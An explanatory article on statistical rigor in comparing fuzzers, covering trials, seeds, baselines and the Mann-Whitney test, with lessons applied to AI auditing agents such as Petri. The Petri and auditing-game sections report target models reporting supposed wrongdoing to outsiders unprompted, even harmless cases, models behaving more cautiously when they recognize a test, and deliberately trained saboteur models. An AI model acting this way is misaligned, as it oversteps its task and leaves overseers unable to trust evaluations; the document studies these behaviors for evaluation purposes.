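# Statistical rigor in comparing fuzzers, and its lessons for evaluating AI auditing agents

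## What does it take to show that one fuzzer or auditing agent is better than another?

A fuzzer is a program that tests another program by feeding it many partly random inputs and watching for failures. *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research by Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), reports that Google, Meta and Oracle use fuzzers on their own products, and that Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously on more than 1,200 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz has found and reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

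An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another AI model, the target model, for hidden or harmful behavior, mostly by talking to it.

Anyone who builds a new version of a fuzzer or auditing agent wants to show that it finds more than the old one. This is hard because both kinds of tool depend on chance. The same fuzzer can produce different results in two runs on the same program, so a higher total from one run may be due to a better tool or only to luck.

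### The fuzzing loop

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how researchers compare fuzzers, summarizes the procedure that most modern fuzzers follow as a short loop. The fuzzer starts with a small collection of inputs. It chooses one, mutates it (makes a few random changes), runs the program on the result and records what happened. If the program did something new, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the collection, so that it can be mutated further. The loop repeats until the fuzzer reaches some goal or runs out of time.

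What counts as "new" depends on what the fuzzer can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed. A gray-box fuzzer such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a popular tool that many later fuzzers build on, also records which parts of the code each input ran.

A toy example in *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, shows why that record helps. A short function called crashme checks in order whether the first four characters of its input are "b", "a", "d" and "!", and fails with an error if all four match. The fuzzer starts from the word "good" and can change it only by deleting a character, inserting one, or flipping a single bit in one.

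Turning "good" into something that begins with "bad!" in one go takes a very lucky combination of changes. The gray-box fuzzer can get there in steps. It produced "bo", which passes the first check and so runs a line of code that "good" never reached, and it kept that input. Later it kept "baof", and then "bad4u". Each input it kept left less to guess. After 30,000 inputs, it had run four of the function's five statements and was one character short of the crash. A black-box version, which started again from "good" every time, had run two statements after the same number of inputs.

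One run of each fuzzer isn't enough to show that the gray-box fuzzer is better, even though its win looks clear and the explanation for it is convincing. On another run, the gray-box fuzzer might have found the "!" or got stuck at "ba".

### Seeds, coverage, timeouts and trials

A fuzzer starts from an input called the seed file. For a video converter, this might be a short, valid video. It can also be an empty file, which Klees and colleagues regard as the most general choice because any program that processes files can take one. A good seed can get the fuzzer past the checks that reject malformed input. *Fuzz testing*, a guide for developers on the Fuchsia operating system, points out that many random mutations fail even simple validation.

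Coverage is the amount of a program's code that the test inputs cause to run. Researchers count it in lines, basic blocks (stretches of code with no branching inside them) or edges (jumps from one block to the next). They measure it because a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code that never runs. But running the faulty line is often not enough to trigger the bug, so coverage is only a proxy for a fuzzer's ability to find bugs, which is harder to measure.

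The timeout is how long the fuzzer may run. Published evaluations have used anything from an hour to weeks, and Klees and colleagues recommend at least 24 hours.

A trial is one complete run from a fresh start. Trials differ partly because the mutations are random. Other causes listed by Schloegel and colleagues include the order in which the computer schedules processes, calls to the system clock, and files that several processes share.

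### A crash is not a bug

Fuzzing is meant to find bugs, but a fuzzer produces crashing inputs, and several of them can come from the same bug. In the toy function, "bad!", "bad!!" and "bad!x" all cause a failure, so a fuzzer that collected all three would have found only one bug. Similarly, if a real program copies its input into a space that is too small, every input above a certain length may crash it.

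Counting bugs requires a rule for deciding when two crashes come from the same bug. Klees and colleagues attributed two crashing inputs to the same bug if a single fix stopped both from crashing the program. They applied this rule to cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes names in compiled C++ code, by running every crashing input they had against 812 successive versions of the program. AFL had labeled 57,142 of these inputs "unique" because each had run a somewhat different pattern of code. Nine fixes stopped all but about a hundred of them from crashing cxxfilt.

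One of the nine bugs caused 31,103 crashing inputs, and another caused just two. Every trial found the same three common bugs, and no trial found all nine. A fuzzer's crash count therefore mostly reflects how often it hit the easy bugs, but a good fuzzer may differ from a mediocre one in how often it finds a rare bug that turns up in only some trials.

The count can also be too low, because some bugs do not crash the program. A program that goes past the end of a list may read a meaningless value and keep running. Researchers therefore often compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report such errors as they happen.

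### How an auditing agent works

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in October 2025. A researcher first writes seed instructions, which describe a situation to test in about a paragraph of ordinary language. An AI model acting as the auditor reads them, makes a plan and opens a conversation with the target model.

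The auditor controls everything the target sees. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), send messages as the user, invent software tools, and make up their results. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. When the conversation is over, a third model, the judge, reads and scores the transcript.

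In one set of tests, the target worked as an agent inside a fictional company and had a routine task, such as summarizing documents. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in those documents. Anthropic tested whether the target would report it to outsiders without being told to, and several models did. Some tried even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

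Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which comes with more than 170 seed instructions and allows up to 30 turns of conversation by default. Its judge can score a transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested. Each score comes with a written justification that cites particular messages. People use the scores partly to find the transcripts that look most worrying, which they then read.

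How well auditing tools work now matters in practice. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral. But a weak auditor and a well-behaved target both produce transcripts with low scores. Anyone who reads a clean report therefore needs some idea of what the auditor would have found if problems had existed, and a team replacing its auditor needs to know that the new one does not miss more.

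### The auditing game

One way to test whether one auditing agent is better than another is to use an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and auditors who don't know what the problem is try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the game in 2025, with people as the auditors. Unlike an ordinary audit, the game provides ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what is really there.

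Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that the game is hard to repeat with human players because a person who has played once knows the answer, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit a large sample. An auditing agent avoids these problems because researchers can start it a hundred times from the same state. They can also give it an extra tool in some runs and see whether its average result improves, which makes the game a controlled experiment.

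Each run needs a stopping point and a way to score the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, stops the agent after it has written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), asks it for ten guesses, and uses a classifier model to decide whether any of them matches the implanted behavior.

An auditing game can measure how often an auditor raises false alarms only if some of the models are benign. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. Two is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but including benign models is the right way to measure one.

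### How far the two cases correspond

The parts of a fuzzing experiment have rough equivalents in an audit:

| Fuzzing a program | Auditing a model |
|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Auditor |
| Program under test | Target model |
| Seed file | Seed instruction |
| Mutated input | The auditor's next message or simulated tool result |
| Crash | The judge's verdict on a transcript |
| Known bug | Implanted behavior |
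| Timeout | Limit on turns or tokens |
| Trial | One audit from a fresh start |
| Code coverage | No settled equivalent |

The match is weakest in the row that pairs a crash with a verdict. Anyone can usually reproduce a crash by rerunning the program on the saved input, but a verdict is one model's reading of a conversation, and another judge may read it differently. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three models from three companies scored each transcript separately. Anthropic also warned that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behavior at all.

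The target model adds two difficulties that a program does not. Its replies are usually sampled partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply the next time. Capable models also often recognize a test and behave more cautiously, so two auditors could get different behavior from the same target just because one is less convincing. When Anthropic rewrote Petri's seed instructions and filtered out implausible auditor messages, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3 percent.

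Known bugs and implanted behaviors share a weakness in that they may not resemble what occurs naturally. Schloegel and colleagues note that bugs inserted by researchers are often shallow and easy for fuzzers to hit, and Anthropic concedes that implanted behaviors may not represent those in real models.

### What every comparison has to settle

Klees and colleagues list the choices behind any claim that a new fuzzer is better than an existing one. The list applies almost unchanged to auditing agents.

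Evaluators also have to choose B, the baseline tool or simple method that A has to beat. A weak baseline makes A look better than it is. If A modifies an older fuzzer, that fuzzer is the obvious baseline, because the two differ only in the modification. For an auditing agent with a new tool, the equivalent baseline is the same agent without that tool.

A fuzzer's results on seven programs matter mainly as evidence of how it would do on all the programs people might use it on, so the claim should be no broader than the sample justifies. At least some of the targets should contain known bugs, or implanted behaviors in the case of models, to provide ground truth for scoring.

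The measure should match the tool's purpose as closely as possible. For fuzzers, the best measure is the number of distinct bugs found, and coverage is the second choice. For auditing agents in an auditing game, it is usually the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent correctly identifies the implanted behavior.

Researchers have to run both tools with the same settings and report those settings. In fuzzing, these are mainly the seed files and the timeout. In an audit, they are the seed instructions, the turn limit, and the models that act as auditor and judge. If A had better seeds than B, or twice the time, the difference in results may be due more to the settings than to the tools.

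Finally, because chance affects every run, researchers need to run multiple trials of each tool on each target and compare the two sets of results with a statistical test. Klees and colleagues generally ran at least 30 trials per configuration. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether results from A tend to rank above results from B and does not assume that either set follows a bell curve. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two tools were equally good. A small p-value is evidence that a difference exists. Researchers need a separate measure, effect size, to judge how large the difference is and whether it justifies switching tools.

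## What went wrong in published comparisons of fuzzers?

Researchers proposed dozens of improved fuzzers in the 2010s, usually with an experiment meant to show that the new tool beat an older one. Klees and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 32 such papers from 2012 to 2018 and found an important flaw in every evaluation. They began with ten influential papers and followed citations in both directions, so the sample was mostly work that other researchers were reading and building on.

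### The 2018 survey

In 17 of the 32 papers, the researchers never said how many trials they ran. Judging from context, Klees and colleagues think these researchers ran only one. In the other 15, the researchers ran several trials, but in 12 of those they compared averages without reporting how much the runs varied.

An average means little without that information. Suppose fuzzer A finds 100 crashes on average and fuzzer B finds 90. If A's runs all fall between 97 and 103 and B's between 87 and 93, A is better. But if both fuzzers' runs range from 20 to 200, the same averages are only weak evidence that A is better. The remaining three teams gave confidence intervals, which show how precisely the runs estimate the average, but left readers to judge by eye whether the gap was real. None of the 32 teams used a statistical test to compare its fuzzer with the baseline.

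Teams were just as haphazard about timeouts and seed files. In 11 papers, at least some of the runs lasted no more than five or six hours, and most teams gave no reason for the timeout they chose. Thirty teams started from a non-empty seed file, but 19 of them didn't describe its contents, so anyone trying to repeat those experiments would have had to guess what the file contained.

Papers tested fuzzers on different programs, which made it hard to combine their results. The median evaluation used seven real programs, usually picked by hand with little explanation. The most popular were from binutils, a collection of utilities for working with compiled code, but only four papers used them, in three different versions. If one team shows that its fuzzer beats AFL on an old version of binutils, and another shows that its own beats AFL on a video converter, readers still can't tell which of the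 two new fuzzers to use.

### Rerunning AFLFast against AFL

A careless experiment can still reach the right answer, so Klees and colleagues checked whether these flaws mattered in practice. They compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that changes which saved inputs the fuzzer works on. AFLFast was a fair choice. It was a recent advance with public code, and its developers had run eight trials per experiment when many teams apparently ran one.

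The new experiment used five programs: cxxfilt, nm and objdump from binutils, the image converter gif2png, and the video converter FFmpeg. Each fuzzer generally ran for at least 30 trials of 24 hours on each program. Including the variations described below, the experiment took more than 50,000 CPU hours. The figures count crashing inputs that AFL labeled unique, so they are better evidence of how easily a comparison's result can reverse than of how many bugs either fuzzer finds.

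Across 30 runs on nm, the median number of crashing inputs was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800, so a team that ran each fuzzer once and got those two results would have reported that AFL found about 50% more. On FFmpeg, the two fuzzers' medians were nearly the same, but the best AFL run found 550 crashing inputs and the worst AFLFast run found 150.

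The seed file mattered even more. The AFLFast developers had started from an empty file, and Klees and colleagues did the same, then tried a small non-empty one. For nm and objdump, this was a compiled "hello world" program; for cxxfilt, 16 random characters of the kind found in encoded C++ names; and for FFmpeg, a short generated video. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

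| Program | AFL, empty seed | AFLFast, empty seed | AFL, non-empty seed | AFLFast, non-empty seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared with the new seed, and its lead on objdump shrank to a single crash. On cxxfilt, the seed made almost no difference. So a reader can't predict the result with one seed by applying a simple correction to the result with another.

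The effect of the seed is even clearer in a third configuration, in which Klees and colleagues switched off AFL's coverage tracking, making it a black-box fuzzer. Starting from an empty file, this version found no crashes in FFmpeg, while ordinary AFL found hundreds. Starting from the generated video, it found about 5,000, while ordinary AFL found 102. Coverage tracking is the main idea behind gray-box fuzzing, yet whether it appeared essential or harmful depended on the seed.

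The timeout could also change which fuzzer won. With three sample files as seeds, no AFL run had found a crash in nm after six hours, while the median AFLFast run had found four. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. Two teams could therefore have run plenty of trials, applied the right test and still announced opposite winners because one stopped at six hours and the other ran for 24. The timeout also mattered on gif2png, where the median AFL run found nothing for 13 hours and then reached about 40 crashes within the next seven. Bugs often cluster in one part of a program, and a fuzzer finds none of them until it reaches that part.

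Finally, the result depended on which programs were tested. With an empty seed, AFLFast was clearly ahead on nm, objdump and cxxfilt, the three programs in which its developers had originally found crashes. The difference was not statistically significant on FFmpeg and gif2png, which other teams had used. On gif2png the medians were 51 and 39, and even 30 trials of each fuzzer were not enough to rule out chance.

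Klees and colleagues roughly reproduced the original AFLFast result under its original conditions, using a later version of AFL that had already adopted some of AFLFast's ideas. Their findings don't show that the result was wrong, but they undermine the general claim that AFLFast is a better fuzzer than AFL. The result showed only that AFLFast found more crashes than AFL from an empty seed on certain programs.

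### Five years of advice

The paper became the standard guide to evaluating fuzzers. To see whether researchers followed it, Schloegel and colleagues identified 289 fuzzing papers published at leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, chose 150 at random, and read them closely.

Some habits had improved. Only 21 of the 150 papers omitted the number of trials, and 56 percent included at least one 24-hour experiment. More than a third of the teams ran a statistical test, whereas none in the earlier survey had. The researchers chose the two samples differently, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement seems clear.

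Still, 63 percent of the papers included no statistical test, and 73 percent reported no measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation or a shaded band on a graph. Fifty-five percent included at least one experiment with fewer than ten trials. Fifteen percent of all the papers used the Mann-Whitney test with five trials or fewer, which can be too few for the test to detect even an obvious difference.

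Half of the teams did not disclose which seed files they had used, and a quarter did not even say what kind. The field had also not settled on common programs to test. Schloegel and colleagues counted 753 different targets across the 150 papers, and 76 percent of them appeared in only one paper.

### Trying to reproduce the results

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of the evaluations of eight published fuzzers, running ten 24-hour trials where the original settings were unsuitable. They could not fully reproduce the claims for any of the eight, and several of the problems they found could not be seen in the published text. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention during the survey, so the result does not estimate how often fuzzing results fail in general.

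MemLock is a fuzzer for bugs that make a program exhaust its memory. Its developers lowered the maximum size of the stack, a region of working memory, for one test program and did not mention this in the paper. Schloegel and colleagues found the reported crashes in that program only when they also lowered the limit. They also traced crashes in three programs to the underlying bugs. MemLock had far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

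FishFuzz's developers measured coverage in a way that favored their own fuzzer. They compiled the target program with a sanitizer, and FishFuzz tracked coverage in both the program and the checks the sanitizer added. It therefore saved inputs that reached new parts of those checks, while the other fuzzers discarded them. The developers then measured every fuzzer's coverage on FishFuzz's version of the program. On cxxfilt, this gave the FishFuzz variant built on AFL++ a lead of 8.44 percent over AFL++. The lead was 1.69 percent when Schloegel and colleagues measured both on an ordinary version of the program.

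EcoFuzz did better than other fuzzers on an unusual measure, the number of execution paths found per input tried. Schloegel and colleagues measured branch coverage over time, which is more common, and found that EcoFuzz did worse than both AFL and AFLFast on nm and objdump. EcoFuzz's developers replied, fairly, that they had set out to optimize paths per execution, but someone choosing a fuzzer could easily have read their graphs as evidence that EcoFuzz explores more code.

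Schloegel and colleagues lacked the material to check two other fuzzers properly. The public code for SoFi, which tests JavaScript engines, was missing essential parts. Firm-AFL, which tests the software inside connected devices, had so little documentation that they could run it on only eight of its 11 targets. The baseline did better on one of those eight.

### Bug reports as evidence

Many teams try to avoid arguments about measurement by pointing to new bugs in real software. They often cite CVEs, which are entries in a public catalog of security vulnerabilities. In the survey by Schloegel and colleagues, 59 of the 150 papers claimed at least one CVE, for a total of 662.

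Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of these, from 35 papers. Developers had acknowledged 145, or 43 percent, and had fixed all but two of those. Another 37 were invalid, for example because they duplicated an earlier report or the developers said the behavior was not a bug. Maintainers had ignored 69, and 88 were still hidden from public view. Some of the hidden entries may well describe serious flaws, so 43 percent is best read as a minimum.

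Some of the ignored reports were about projects that their maintainers had abandoned years earlier or that hardly anyone used. Others were about minor faults, such as a memory leak in a tool that runs only briefly. Schloegel and colleagues also found six CVEs for the same bug in a small JavaScript engine, whose maintainers had never acknowledged it. Browser developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities that the SoFi paper claimed in their engines, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. But for 18 of the 35 papers, developers had fixed every bug behind the claimed CVEs.

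Even a list of real, new bugs is weak evidence that one fuzzer is better than another. If a team runs its new fuzzer for months on a program that nobody has tested before, it may find 20 bugs that an old fuzzer would have found in a weekend. The list shows that the new fuzzer works, but the team can't tell whether it is better without running the old one on the same program for the same amount of time.

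### Unsuitable baselines

More trials and better statistical tests reduce the risk of mistaking luck for a real improvement. They don't correct for an unfair baseline, because a fuzzer can beat a bad baseline in all of a hundred runs.

The simplest mistake is to leave out the strongest competing fuzzer. Schloegel and colleagues judged that 20 percent of the papers they surveyed omitted at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer. Another 3 percent did not compare their new fuzzer with the one it was built on. AFL was the most common baseline, used in 35 percent of the papers, while only 9 percent included AFL++, its successor, whose maintainers keep adding techniques from published research. AFL++ existed for only part of the survey period, which explains some of the gap, but beating plain AFL became less impressive as AFL++ improved.

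**Outdated baselines.** Comparing a new tool with an old version of the right fuzzer can be just as misleading. FuzzJIT looks for bugs in JIT compilers, the parts of a browser that translate JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Its developers reported that it covered between 16 and 33 percent more code than Fuzzilli, an established fuzzer for JavaScript engines. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, FuzzJIT covered between 2 and 12 percent less. They suspect that the original team had used an old copy of Fuzzilli from a benchmark collection, while FuzzJIT was based on a newer one. If so, part of the reported improvement came from changes that Fuzzilli's own developers had made between the two versions. The FuzzJIT team did not respond to their request for help, so this remains a guess. Firm-AFL's public code has a similar mismatch, with AFL 2.06b as the baseline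 and AFL 2.52b inside the new tool.

Researchers know their own fuzzer well and have an incentive to find settings that suit it, but they rarely put as much effort into tuning the fuzzers they compare it with. DARWIN, a fuzzer whose paper won a distinguished paper award in 2023, was compared with an older fuzzer called MOpt, which DARWIN's developers had adapted to a newer version of AFL. MOpt did very badly in their results, but the original version did not when Schloegel and colleagues ran it. They suspect that the adaptation accidentally restricted which mutations MOpt could use.

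The new tool can be misconfigured too. FuzzBench, Google's standard platform for comparing fuzzers, ran DARWIN with an option that DARWIN's developers said made it worse and was never meant to be on. Schloegel and colleagues turned the option off for their main experiments. In a separate test on seven programs, they found that it slightly reduced performance overall, though not significantly on any single program. A neutral party can misconfigure a fuzzer without noticing, and asking the developers is often the only way to find out.

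**Unequal resources.** In 5 percent of the papers, the fuzzers did not get the same computing resources. One team gave its own fuzzer twice as many processor cores as the others. In four papers, all fuzzers got the same running time, but the new one could analyze the program or prepare its seeds before the clock started. A user who has 24 hours would have to fit that preparation into them. Another team gave every fuzzer the same number of inputs to try, which favors fuzzers that choose inputs cleverly but slowly, because the extra time isn't counted. For a further 15 percent of papers, Schloegel and colleagues could not work out whether resources had been divided fairly.

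A fair comparison also requires giving each fuzzer equivalent seeds. PolyFuzz tests programs written in more than one language, and its public files contained 58 seeds for one image-processing target, compared with 39 for its competitor Atheris. Schloegel and colleagues ran PolyFuzz on both sets. Before any fuzzing, the smaller set reached 218 edges and the larger set reached 814. Starting with nearly four times the coverage could give a fuzzer an advantage that lasts all day. PolyFuzz's developers said they had used the same benchmark seeds for every fuzzer in the paper, but they had not kept the files, so nobody can check this.

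**Bundled changes.** A new fuzzer usually differs from its baseline in several ways, so even a fair comparison that favors it does not show which changes helped. DARWIN's central idea was to choose mutations with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the choices that have worked well and varies them. Its developers reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs. Schloegel and colleagues found it ahead on four of 18, so it seems to have kept some of its advantage.

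They then built a version of DARWIN that changed its preferences among mutations at random instead of by evolution, but was otherwise identical, and found no statistically significant difference between the two. Any advantage DARWIN has over AFL may therefore come from varying the preferences at all, or from some other detail of the code. This kind of control is easy to run because only one component has to be replaced, and the original team would have learned much more about their idea from it than from another comparison with AFL. The result does not prove that evolution contributes nothing, but the team had reported an improvement over AFL of only 1.73 percent, so there is little improvement for evolution to explain.

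### The dispute over neural program smoothing

All of these problems appeared in the debate over whether neural networks make fuzzers better. A fuzzer has trouble choosing which bytes of an input to change, because most changes make no difference and then one abruptly sends the program down a different branch. In neural program smoothing, the fuzzer trains a neural network to predict which branches an input will take. The network's predictions change gradually as the input changes, so the fuzzer can calculate which bytes affect them the most and concentrate its mutations on those.

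Neuzz and MTFuzz, the best-known fuzzers of this kind, did well in their developers' experiments. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program Smoothing Based Fuzzing*, pointed out that those experiments used a limited set of programs. They ran both fuzzers on 28 open-source projects and found that coverage could be unstable.

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) reached a harsher verdict in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*. They ran the fuzzers on 23 programs, with 30 trials of 24 hours each, which is about as thorough as such comparisons get. They also wrote Neuzz++ to remove some practical limitations of Neuzz. It did better than Neuzz, but standard gray-box fuzzers still beat the neural ones almost every time.

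Much of their explanation for the earlier, more favorable results concerns the baselines. The earlier experiments left out AFL++ and ran the standard fuzzers in a slow mode that restarts the program for each input, instead of the faster persistent mode, in which the program handles many inputs without restarting. This is a serious handicap, since a fuzzer's main strength is the number of inputs it can try. The neural fuzzers also used a GPU, a processor suited to training neural networks, which the standard fuzzers could not use. The money for a GPU could have bought more ordinary processors to run more copies of AFL, so equal hours did not mean equal resources.

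Neuzz's developers disputed this. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, She, Pei and colleagues (2024) called the main conclusion "entirely wrong" and blamed four errors in the other team's setup: an initialization bug in persistent mode, a program crash, and separate mistakes in collecting the training data and the results. They also said that Nicolae and colleagues had trained the network on noisy data without cleaning it first, which would drastically reduce Neuzz's performance.

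If the errors are real, the size of the re-evaluation doesn't make up for them. It ran Neuzz 690 times, with 30 trials on each of 23 programs, but a bug in the setup can bias all 690 runs in the same direction. The statistical test would then give strong evidence only that a broken copy of Neuzz is worse than AFL.

Even if the rebuttal is sound, part of the criticism would still hold. The errors that She and colleagues allege are all in the 2023 experiment, so they do not affect whether the earlier experiments gave the standard fuzzers a fair chance. It is also still uncertain how well Neuzz does against AFL. Even if it wins when everything is set up correctly, it might lose to AFL++, the fuzzer someone would actually use instead, so beating AFL is not enough to justify choosing Neuzz.

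The easiest remedy would have been for the two teams to agree on a working copy of Neuzz before anyone started the long runs. Nicolae and colleagues did publish their code and data, which at least let the other team look for specific errors.

### Slow progress in AFL++

If published improvements were cumulative and as large as reported, fuzzers should have become much better over the years. AFL++ is a good fuzzer to check because its maintainers deliberately incorporate research. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) describes 645,000 CPU hours of experiments on how its code coverage has changed. That is roughly 74 years on one processor core, and about 13 times what the AFLFast experiments required.

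Some techniques produced gains individually, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The researchers saw the same pattern in Fuzzilli and in LibAFL, another fuzzing project that has reimplemented many published techniques. *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (Schiller, 2026), a dissertation that includes the AFL++ study, reports that performance did not improve consistently across six years of versions and sometimes got worse.

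A plateau could also have less damning explanations. The fuzzers may already reach most of the reachable code in the test programs, and a fuzzer can get better at finding bugs without covering more code. The result also applies only to techniques that made it into AFL++, since even an excellent idea could not have raised its coverage if the maintainers never adopted it.

The researchers surveyed 405 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 60 that extended AFL or AFL++, which should have been the easiest to merge. The maintainers had adopted ideas from only a small fraction of these. The main obstacles were results that nobody could reproduce, reliance on complicated outside software, and benefits too small to matter in practice.

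These obstacles follow fairly directly from how researchers compared fuzzers. A maintainer who adds a technique has to keep it working for years, and a 2 percent gain over an old version of AFL, measured from an unknown seed in a handful of trials, is a poor reason to do that work. A researcher can publish such a gain without finding out whether it holds in a fuzzer that people use. The researchers concluded, when they discussed their findings with the AFL++ maintainers, that academic work and practical fuzzing were drifting further apart.

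One of the more useful improvements is simply to restart the fuzzer from time to time. A gray-box fuzzer saves only inputs that do something new, so an input saved early can keep out later ones that reach the same code but would have been better to build on. Schiller calls this input shadowing and found that restarts improved both exploration and bug discovery. Klees and colleagues had suggested trying restarts in 2018, after noticing that no single run on cxxfilt found all nine bugs.

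## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Klees and colleagues generally ran each fuzzer 30 times, while Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Neither number suits every comparison. A handful of runs is enough if one fuzzer finds twice as much as another in every run, but even a thousand are too few if the real difference is 1 percent and results typically vary by 20 percent from run to run. Researchers can estimate how many runs they need in advance, but they first need to know how a statistical test uses them.

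### The Mann-Whitney U test and Â12

Suppose fuzzers A and B each get five 24-hour runs on the same program. A finds 12, 16, 17, 20 and 23 bugs, and B finds 9, 11, 14, 15 and 18. The Mann-Whitney U test pairs every run of A with every run of B, which makes 25 pairings, and counts how many A wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The run with 12 bugs beats two of B's runs, the runs with 16 and 17 beat four each, and the runs with 20 and 23 beat all five. A wins 20 pairings, so U is 20.

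Dividing U by the number of pairings gives an effect size called Â12, the chance that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B. Here it is 20/25, or 0.80. A value of 0.5 means neither fuzzer tends to win, and 1 means every run of A beat every run of B. *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of how a benchmark's properties affect which fuzzer wins, calls Â12 the preferred effect size for comparing fuzzers. However, only 10 percent of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues surveyed reported it.

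The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. If the fuzzers were equally good and all ten runs were ranked together, A's five results would be equally likely to take any of the 252 possible sets of five places. A wins at least 20 pairings in 19 of those sets, and B does in another 19, so the two-sided p-value is 38/252, or 0.15. Although A won 80 percent of the pairings, five runs each are too few to rule out luck at the usual 5 percent level. A would have needed to win at least 23 of the 25.

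Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, recommend the U test over the more familiar t-test, which compares averages and assumes results roughly follow a bell curve. They also point out that the two tests measure different things. Suppose fuzzer A takes ten hours to find a bug in every run, while fuzzer B takes nine hours in four runs out of five and 23 hours in the fifth. A has the lower average, 10 hours against 11.8, but B is faster in 80 percent of pairings. Someone paying for hundreds of runs should prefer A, while a developer with time for only one run before a release may prefer B.

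Some results are yes or no, such as whether a run found a particular bug before the timeout. Arcuri and Briand recommend Fisher's exact test for these. If A finds the bug in eight runs out of ten and B in three out of ten, the two-sided p-value is 0.07. Yes-or-no results contain less information than counts or times, so with ten runs each, even a gap of 50 percentage points can fail to be significant at the 5 percent level.

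### Why three runs are never enough

Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which two fuzzers are run three times each. One covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code, and the other covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Hardly anyone would put this difference down to luck, but it isn't statistically significant under the U test.

The test uses only the order of the results, so a gap of 200 counts the same as a gap of one. With three runs each, the six results can be split between fuzzers A and B in 20 ways. Every run of A beats every run of B in one of these, and the reverse happens in another. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so three runs each can never reach 0.05. With four runs each, the minimum falls to 2/70, or 0.03, but the p-value rises above 0.05 if the weaker fuzzer wins even one of the 16 pairings.

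Schloegel and colleagues suggest permutation tests and bootstrap methods instead. A permutation test shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the runs and checks how often the difference in averages is at least as large as the real one. The test uses the size of the gap, which can help with larger samples. It doesn't help with three runs per fuzzer, because there are still only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is still 0.10.

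With only three runs per fuzzer, adding runs is better than switching to a test that gives a smaller p-value. A bootstrap can give a smaller one. It resamples the observed runs with replacement, so the same run can appear twice, to estimate how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the experiment. But three runs allow only ten distinct resamples for each fuzzer, and none of them can contain an unusually bad run that didn't happen to occur. A t-test would give a very small p-value in the example, but it assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three runs.

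Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs where possible. This is reasonable for the many algorithms that finish in seconds, but comparing two fuzzers on one program with 24-hour runs would take 48,000 CPU hours. With so many runs, nearly any two fuzzers would show a statistically significant difference, since two fuzzers almost never perform identically, so the effect size would matter much more than the p-value.

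### Comparing many fuzzers at once

At a 5 percent significance level, two equally good fuzzers will appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. Eleven fuzzers make 55 pairs. If all 11 were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive on a single program would be 94 percent. The pairs share runs, which lowers the figure, but a false positive would still be more likely than not.

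The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 55 comparisons, each p-value would have to be below 0.0009. With five runs per fuzzer, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so no difference could be significant. With seven runs, a difference could be significant only if every run of one fuzzer beat every run of the other.

Arcuri and Briand advise against the correction. If two comparisons each have a p-value of 0.04, neither is significant at the corrected level of 0.025, so a researcher might be tempted to publish only one of them and call it significant. They would rather researchers report every p-value. They also argue that someone choosing between tools of similar cost should normally pick the one that did better, even when the p-value is 0.06, because refusing to choose wastes the information.

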